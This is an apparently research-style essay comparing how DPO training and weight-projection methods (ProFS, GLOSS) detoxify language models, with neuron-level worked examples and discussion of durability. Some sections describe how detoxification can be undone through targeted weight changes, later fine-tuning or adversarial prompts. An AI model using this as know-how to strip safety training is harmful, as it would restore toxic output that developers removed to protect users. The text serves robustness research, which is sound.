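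These percentages are almost exactly what we would expect by chance. If a value vector's three signs were independent coin flips, they would all agree with probability 2/8, so they would conflict 75% of the time. We may therefore learn little about toxicity from this result. Most neurons probably have no consistent relation to toxicity, which wasn't visible with the single probe because it gave every neuron just one sign.

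The difficulty also reflects a difference between the two methods. An activation is one number that scales a neuron's entire value vector. If a neuron has a positive activation and a value vector with components 1 and −1 along two toxic directions, lowering the activation reduces what the neuron adds along the first direction but also what it subtracts along the second. Projection sets both components to zero, so it doesn't require classifying the neuron as toxic or not. DPO can still reduce toxicity along several directions by combining changes across many neurons, but it can't do so by changing one activation.

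### Silencing 500 toxic vectors

Duan and colleagues ran a larger ablation while developing GLOSS, their projection method. In GPT-2 medium and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, they scaled down the activations of the most toxic value vectors during generation. Completely silencing the top 500 lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3.

They conclude that the remaining vectors can reconstruct toxic content through linear combinations. This is true of almost any content, because each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 value vectors in a space of 1,024 dimensions. Even if all 500 came from one layer, the other 3,596 could still produce essentially any direction. The argument therefore doesn't show that the model actually replaces the silenced neurons in this way. The small drop in toxicity is more direct evidence, and it agrees with Yang's patching results.

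Other tests by Duan's group show that toxic vectors still contribute to toxicity when they fire strongly. Multiplying their positive activations by 10 rapidly increased toxicity. In Qwen3, reversing activation signs to steer all the value vectors away from the toxic direction brought toxicity close to zero. So silencing the top 500 doesn't have a large effect because it removes too few of the contributions, or the wrong ones.

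The ablation also provides a rough comparison with ProFS. On GPT-2 medium, with the same scorer and prompts, ProFS lowered toxicity by about 0.21, more than twice as much as silencing 500 neurons. ProFS therefore seems to depend on many neurons outside the most toxic few, as DPO does, though the two methods do different things to those neurons.

### Four neurons under DPO and projection

For example, suppose a layer has four neurons, one from each of Yang's groups. In each value vector, the first number is the toxic component and the second stands for everything else. In the DPO column, we assume that training changes only the activations.

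| Neuron | Value vector | Original activation | Activation after DPO | Value vector after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.8 | (0, 1) |
| TN | (1, 2) | −0.1 | −0.15 | (0, 2) |
| AP | (−1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.7 | (0, 2) |
| AN | (−3, 1) | −0.1 | −0.05 | (0, 1) |

The layer's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its activation. This output is (1.7, 1.7) in the original model, (0.9, 1.85) after DPO and (0, 1.7) after projection. DPO roughly halves the first coordinate, which is the toxic part, and slightly increases the second, while projection removes the toxic part and leaves the second unchanged.

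If another prompt raises the TP neuron's activation to 3 in both models while the other neurons' activations stay the same, the DPO model's toxic output rises from 0.9 to 5.3. The projected model's toxic output stays at zero because ProFS filters out toxic directions before they reach the residual stream, according to *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026).

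The changes for each neuron along the toxic direction are also informative:

| Neuron | Toxic output before | Change from DPO | Change from projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | +2.0 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| TN | −0.1 | −0.05 | +0.1 |
| AP | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| AN | +0.3 | −0.15 | −0.3 |
| Total | +1.7 | −0.8 | −1.7 |

Both methods reduce what TP and AN neurons add to toxicity. DPO also increases what TN and AP neurons subtract from it, while projection removes that subtraction. In Yang's data, TN and AP neurons make up 40% to 49% of the neurons that write less along the probe after DPO. Deleting the probe's direction with activations unchanged would instead raise their negative contributions to zero. Projection would still lower toxicity as long as the TP and AN contributions were larger in total, as they are here.

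### What remains of the bypass account

The patching results are consistent with the shift in the residual stream that Lee and colleagues found, but not with the idea that this shift works mainly by silencing toxic neurons. Thousands of small activation changes themselves shift the residual stream, which can directly lower the scores of toxic words.

Steering can reduce toxicity by such a direct route. Yang's group subtracted a multiple of the probe from the last layer's residual stream, after nearly all the neurons had acted. This achieved 50% to 94% of DPO's toxicity reduction, depending on the model (70% on GPT-2 medium). However, it also lowered F1 on Llama from 0.225 to 0.187.

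Yang's group found that DPO leaves value vectors almost unchanged in newer models too. The vectors' cosine similarity with the originals was 0.99 in all four models, even though the group used a learning rate ten times as high as Lee's. They also penalized departures from the original model's predictions and tuned the penalty's strength for each model. Like Lee's group, they attribute the small, scattered changes to regularization, but they do not report results without it.

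Toxic neurons still play a special, though smaller, role in DPO. In GPT-2 medium, 59 toxic neurons, or 0.06% of all neurons, account for about a fifth of DPO's effect. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* separately reports that, across the toxic texts in its test data, DPO changed activations most in the neurons that pointed most strongly toward or away from toxicity, and least in the neutral ones. This is consistent with the near-zero correlation in Yang's data, which concerns whether activations rise or fall, while the later measurement concerns only the size of the change. A U-shaped pattern can have a linear correlation of zero.

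### The same test on a projected model

Changing activations can reproduce much of DPO's effect. None of these studies patches activations from a model edited by ProFS or GLOSS, so we don't know how much of ProFS's effect also passes through activations.

One could separate the two routes in GPT-2 medium by combining parts of the original and projected models. Running the original value vectors with the projected model's activations would measure the effect of the activations alone, and running the projected value vectors with the original activations would measure the effect of the deletion. Activations in layer 15, the first edited layer, stay the same for a given text, so any effect through activations would have to come from layers 16 to 24. If the first combination produced much less toxic text, ProFS would have more in common with DPO than its formula suggests.

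Lee's group traced DPO's shift in GPT-2 medium to tiny changes in tens of thousands of value vectors, but Yang's patches did not include those changes. A useful experiment would put only DPO's value vectors into the original model, keeping the original activations, to measure how much the vectors contribute together.

A partial projection could also connect these experiments with the patching of toxic neurons. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) writes projection with an extra matrix M that selects which value vectors to edit:

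W_new = W − αUUᵀWM

The columns of U are the directions to delete, and α sets how much of each component to remove. With α = 1 and M selecting only the 256 most toxic neurons, the edit would delete their toxic components and leave every other value vector unchanged. Duan's ablation suggests that this would lower toxicity only a little. If the edit instead achieved most of ProFS's reduction, ProFS and DPO would differ in which neurons they depend on as well as in what they change.

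## What the two mechanisms imply for robustness and reversal

ProFS deletes part of what neurons write, while DPO leaves the toxic value vectors in place and mainly changes how strongly neurons fire. Whether this makes a projected model more likely than a DPO-trained one to stay detoxified depends on what might reverse the change. An operator may want to roll it back, later fine-tuning may undo it by accident, or someone may try to restore the toxicity on purpose. Researchers have measured the toxicity of DPO-trained models after further training, but there seems to be no such measurement for ProFS or GLOSS, and no direct comparison.

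### Rolling back the change

Anyone who has kept the original weights can undo either method by restoring them. DPO needs a frozen copy of the original model during training, so the operator has one at least until training ends. If the operator used LoRA and no one has merged the added matrices into the weights, discarding those matrices restores the original model.

For ProFS, the operator can keep only the deleted part, PW. This equals V(VᵀW), where the columns of V are the deleted directions, so the operator can store just V and VᵀW. In GPT-2 medium, these two matrices have 10,240 entries per layer, compared with 4.2 million in the value matrix.

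Without the original weights, the deletion is permanent. Let W′ = (I − P)W be the edited matrix. For any matrix M of the same shape as W,

(I − P)(W + PM) = (I − P)W = W′

because (I − P)P = 0. The edited matrix could have come from W or from any W + PM, and W′ alone can't settle which. If the first axis is toxic, the value vectors (3, 4) and (−7, 4) both become (0, 4), although the first promoted toxic words and the second suppressed them. One can still work out which directions are missing, but not how much each neuron used to write along them. With two directions and 4,096 neurons, this loses 8,192 numbers per layer, or 81,920 across the ten edited layers of GPT-2 medium.

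As with weight projection, no one can compute the original weights from a DPO-trained model alone. But DPO changes the weights so little that the toxic vectors survive almost intact, so restoring the toxic ability doesn't require the exact original weights.

Permanent deletion protects a model only if the unedited version is unavailable. GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 are free to download, so anyone who wants a toxic model can use the unedited weights. Permanence matters more when a developer releases only the edited weights.

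### Restored toxicity in GPT-2 medium

Lee and colleagues found that a small change to weights that DPO had left intact returned GPT-2 medium to roughly its original toxicity. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, compared with 0.453 for the model before DPO, while perplexity stayed at about 23.3.

The DPO model became toxic again after it was altered, so DPO had not removed its ability to write toxic text. Its perplexity remained above the untouched model's 21.7, however, so the change did not undo the damage DPO had done to its general predictions.

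The result is weaker evidence about how DPO lowered toxicity. Lee's group doesn't report what the same change does to the model without DPO. If the change would raise that model's score far above 0.453, then the altered DPO model still has much of DPO's protection, and the two scores, 0.458 and 0.453, are close partly by luck.

It is also weak evidence about larger models. In the patching experiments, toxic neurons accounted for about 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium but only 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, so a result that depends on a few weights may not hold in larger models. Those models could be harder to change back in this way, or there could be other easy ways to do it. A deliberate change to chosen weights is also a poor guide to the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, which isn't aimed at those weights.

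Lee's group asked whether a more robust method could remove the toxic regions of a model instead of bypassing them. ProFS is close to that idea, but it removes very little of the network.

### What the projection leaves untouched

| Part of GPT-2 medium | After ProFS | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Value matrices, layers 15–24 | Two directions deleted per layer | These matrices can't write along their own layer's deleted directions |
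| Value matrices, layers 1–14 | Unchanged | They can still write toxic content |
| Key vectors, all layers | Unchanged | Toxic neurons can still fire |
| Attention, all layers | Unchanged | It can write along deleted directions and copy words from the prompt |
| Token embeddings and output vectors | Unchanged | A state that points toward a swear word still makes that word likely |

The 81,920 deleted numbers amount to about 0.02% of the model's 355 million parameters. Uppaal and colleagues list editing only the feed-forward blocks as a limitation and suggest that work on attention could lead to more robust edits.

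ProFS leaves gaps even among the layers it edits, because it computes a separate subspace for each. Duan and colleagues found that the top toxic directions of some layers were nearly identical, such as those of layers 13 and 14 in GPT-2 medium, while others differed considerably. If the direction removed from layer 16 is 30 degrees away from the one removed from layer 15, a value vector of length one in layer 16 can still have a component of up to 0.5 along layer 15's direction. GLOSS closes this gap by using a single subspace but, like ProFS, does not edit attention.

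Another experiment by Duan's group illustrates why the unchanged output vectors matter. They averaged a model's internal states over 1,000 harmless Wikipedia sentences, then added a large multiple of a toxic direction taken from a middle layer. The tokens that the average state promoted changed from ordinary word fragments to swear words in both the first and last layers. The models were unedited, and a large enough multiple almost guarantees this outcome. But projection doesn't change how the model turns its final state into words, so the effect should be similar in a projected model if attention or a lower layer writes along a toxic direction.

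Edited models still use offensive words. Besides asking about the origin of a swear word, Uppaal's group asked the edited Mistral 7B for an educational piece on why a list of obscenities and slurs can be harmful. The output explained that such words can offend people and repeated several of them as examples, including a racial slur.

Uppaal and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted the model to remain able to discuss these subjects, which is surely desirable in a detoxified model. But it also means that the edit lowered the model's tendency to swear while leaving the words and information about them in the model, and later training could build on both.

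### Toxicity after later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can undo detoxification even when the new data is harmless. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) used LoRA to further train six models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Each model made a single pass through Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. They then gave the models 2,400 prompts, most of them from RealToxicityPrompts, and counted the continuations that a hate-speech classifier marked as toxic.

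| Model | Base model (%) | After developer's tuning (%) | After Dolly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | – | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | – | 3.9 | 6.4 |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models, while the sixth, Llama 2 7B, showed no credible change. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B lost nearly nine-tenths of the toxicity reduction their developers achieved, and Gemma 2B became more toxic than its base model.

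Later training doesn't always have this effect. Hawkins and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other people had adapted to Chinese and German, and found no credible difference in toxicity between these and the developer's version. The developers used several kinds of training, so the results aren't specific to DPO. The study also measured output rather than neuron activity, and a model may become more toxic without the same neurons firing again.

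*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* tests DPO itself, on GPT-2 and Gemma 2B. It concludes that fine-tuning easily undoes DPO's detoxification, and proposes Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization (REPO), which is harder to undo. REPO uses the same toxicity pairs as DPO. It trains a small classifier to detect toxic text from the language model's internal state at each token, and trains the language model to defeat that classifier while keeping its predictions on non-toxic text close to those of the original model. If the final states for toxic and non-toxic text became identical, the next-token probabilities would be identical too.

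REPO left GPT-2 small less toxic than DPO did, with toxicity scores of 0.096 and 0.151 respectively on the toxic half of the pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned the detoxified models on 1,000 of the non-toxic texts. This is the closest published test of accidental reversal in a DPO-trained model.

That test differs somewhat from ordinary fine-tuning because its non-toxic texts came from the original GPT-2 medium. Training on them pulls a model toward the original's behavior, which may restore toxicity faster than training on unrelated text would. The test also favors REPO, whose training already keeps the model close to the original on this kind of text, so further training on it may change the model less.

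REPO's durability is only indirect evidence that projection is durable. It shows that a method which changes internal states can outlast one that only compares the probabilities of texts, but REPO trains the whole network, and ProFS is not among the baselines. Two of the baselines that did worse than REPO also change internal states (one of them, RMU, pushes the states for unwanted text toward random directions), so changing internal states is not enough to make a change last.

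Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, offers similarly discouraging but indirect evidence. According to the same paper, earlier studies found that a little fine-tuning, sometimes on a handful of unrelated examples, restored abilities that unlearning had seemed to remove. These results show that knowledge can seem removed when it isn't, but most of those unlearning methods don't delete weight components as ProFS does, so the results don't establish how long a projection would last.

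### Whether a deletion would last longer

After ProFS, later training can make the edited matrix write along the deleted directions again. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by Δ, the matrix's component in the toxic subspace goes from zero to PΔ. The original component along one direction was a list of 4,096 numbers, one for each neuron. A random change would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 with that list, so it would be very unlikely to restore the old pattern.

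Toxicity is more likely to return if the model is trained on web text with some swearing in it, which would steadily make swear words more probable. Clean text would have little such effect. The toxicity could return through a different set of neurons that learns to promote the same words.

DPO's effect seems more vulnerable than ProFS's to changes elsewhere in the network, since training that shifts the residual stream could make toxic neurons fire again. The ProFS deletion remains intact as long as the edited matrices don't change, so an operator could preserve it by freezing them during fine-tuning.

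Knowledge editing, which changes weights to alter particular facts, provides indirect evidence on this. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in several models, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated reasoning questions. The edits' success rates generally fell, but by very different amounts. For one set of facts, full fine-tuning cut the success rate by an average of 4.5% in GPT-J and 74% in Llama 2.

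AlphaEdit, one of the methods in that study, also uses a projection. Its edits usually decayed more than those of MEMIT, a comparable method without a projection. After 1,000 edits to Llama 2, LoRA training lowered AlphaEdit's success rate from 93% to 50%. AlphaEdit places new facts in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite those directions freely because this barely affects the training loss.

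ProFS may withstand disturbances better than AlphaEdit for two reasons, though both still need to be tested by measurement. First, almost any disturbance can damage the information that AlphaEdit adds, but a disturbance is unlikely to restore the information that ProFS removes, as the cosine of 0.016 suggests. Second, the directions that ProFS deletes strongly affect word probabilities, so training on clean text would tend to work against refilling them with toxic content.

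The studies of fact edits also disagree about whether freezing the edited layers helps. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edits lasted longer when later training avoided the edited layer, especially when it changed only distant layers. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers damaged edits more than training the whole model, possibly because a model with some layers frozen has to change the others more to learn the same task. Freezing the value matrices of a projected model would preserve the deletion, but the other layers could still learn to produce toxic text.

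An operator who has kept P can also repeat the edit after fine-tuning:

(I − P)(W′ + Δ) = W′ + (I − P)Δ

Repeating the edit after fine-tuning removes any changes along the deleted directions and keeps the other changes to that matrix. If fine-tuning turns the value vector (0, 4) into (0.3, 4.1), repeating the edit gives (0, 4.1). This takes very little time and needs no new pairs, whereas repeating DPO requires another training run. But fine-tuning can change which directions carry toxic content, so the old P may no longer be right. Computing a new P would require running the pairs through the model again.

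### Adversarial prompts

A prompt can also bring out toxicity without changing any weights. In artificial-language experiments, Jain and colleagues found that DPO and other safety training acted mainly on unsafe inputs. Adversarial inputs produced activations much like those of safe inputs, so the training had little effect on them.

Projection applies the same filter whatever the prompt, which is a good reason to expect it to cope better with unusual ones.

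Duan's group tested this with GLOSS on Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using two automated methods of generating adversarial prompts. With both methods, all three edited models were much less toxic than the unedited ones. The group reports the strongest protection for the largest model and suggests that its toxic subspace is easier to isolate. But with GLOSS, that model also had the lowest toxicity score on ordinary prompts, so its better result on adversarial prompts may have little to do with resistance to them.

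The test compares GLOSS only with models that have no defense, so it doesn't show that projection resists such prompts better than DPO does. The prompt-generating methods also don't seem to have been designed to target projection. This matters because *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* reports that some unlearning methods withstood standard adversarial prompts but later failed against adapted ones. The experiment can't support Duan and colleagues' claim that removing the toxic subspace impairs harmful generation however sophisticated the prompt is, because attention and the output vectors are unchanged.

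### Compression

People often compress models by rounding their weights to a coarse grid. Rounding might erase DPO's changes because they are so small, but none of these studies measures toxicity after compression.

A rough calculation suggests that rounding the weights would largely preserve DPO's shift. In the earlier GPT-2 medium example, DPO changed each of 77,824 value vectors by 0.001 in a coordinated direction. Spread evenly over 1,024 entries, that is about 0.00003 per weight. If the grid points are 0.05 apart, DPO changes the rounded value of only about one weight in 1,600, but it changes that value by the full 0.05. The average change therefore stays the same, as long as the weights are spread evenly between grid points. Added up over all the neurons, the random rounding errors mostly cancel, and the total shift stays within about 0.02 of the original 3.9.

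Rounding would make a projection slightly inexact, because it would give the value vectors small components along the deleted directions. These would be rounding errors, unrelated to the components the projection removed. On this reasoning, rounding alone should not eliminate either method's effect. But compression also disturbs the rest of the network, and only an experiment could show how that affects toxicity.

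### Separating durability from broken text

A low toxicity score can be a misleading starting point for such tests. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined two editing methods on six models, including DINM, which trains a single value matrix. Stronger edits often produced fewer unsafe answers but more repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car." in reply to a harmful question. A safety classifier accepts such an answer because it contains nothing harmful. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification. They also found that edits worked less well when they targeted several kinds of unsafe behavior at once.

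They did not test projection, but the problem could affect it, since ProFS output is more repetitive than DPO output and GLOSS has produced at least one looping answer. If repetition accounts for part of a projected model's low toxicity score, fine-tuning on good text could make its writing fluent again and so raise the score, even without teaching it anything toxic. Measuring only toxicity would then wrongly suggest that the edit had worn off.

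A fair comparison would therefore start with a projected model and a DPO-trained model that have similar toxicity, perplexity and repetition, and fine-tune both on the same harmless data. It should also fine-tune the unedited model, because the data alone may change how often a model swears. A second run with the projected value matrices frozen would help show where any reversal occurs. If toxicity still returned in that run, the cause must be changes in parts of the model that the projection never edited.
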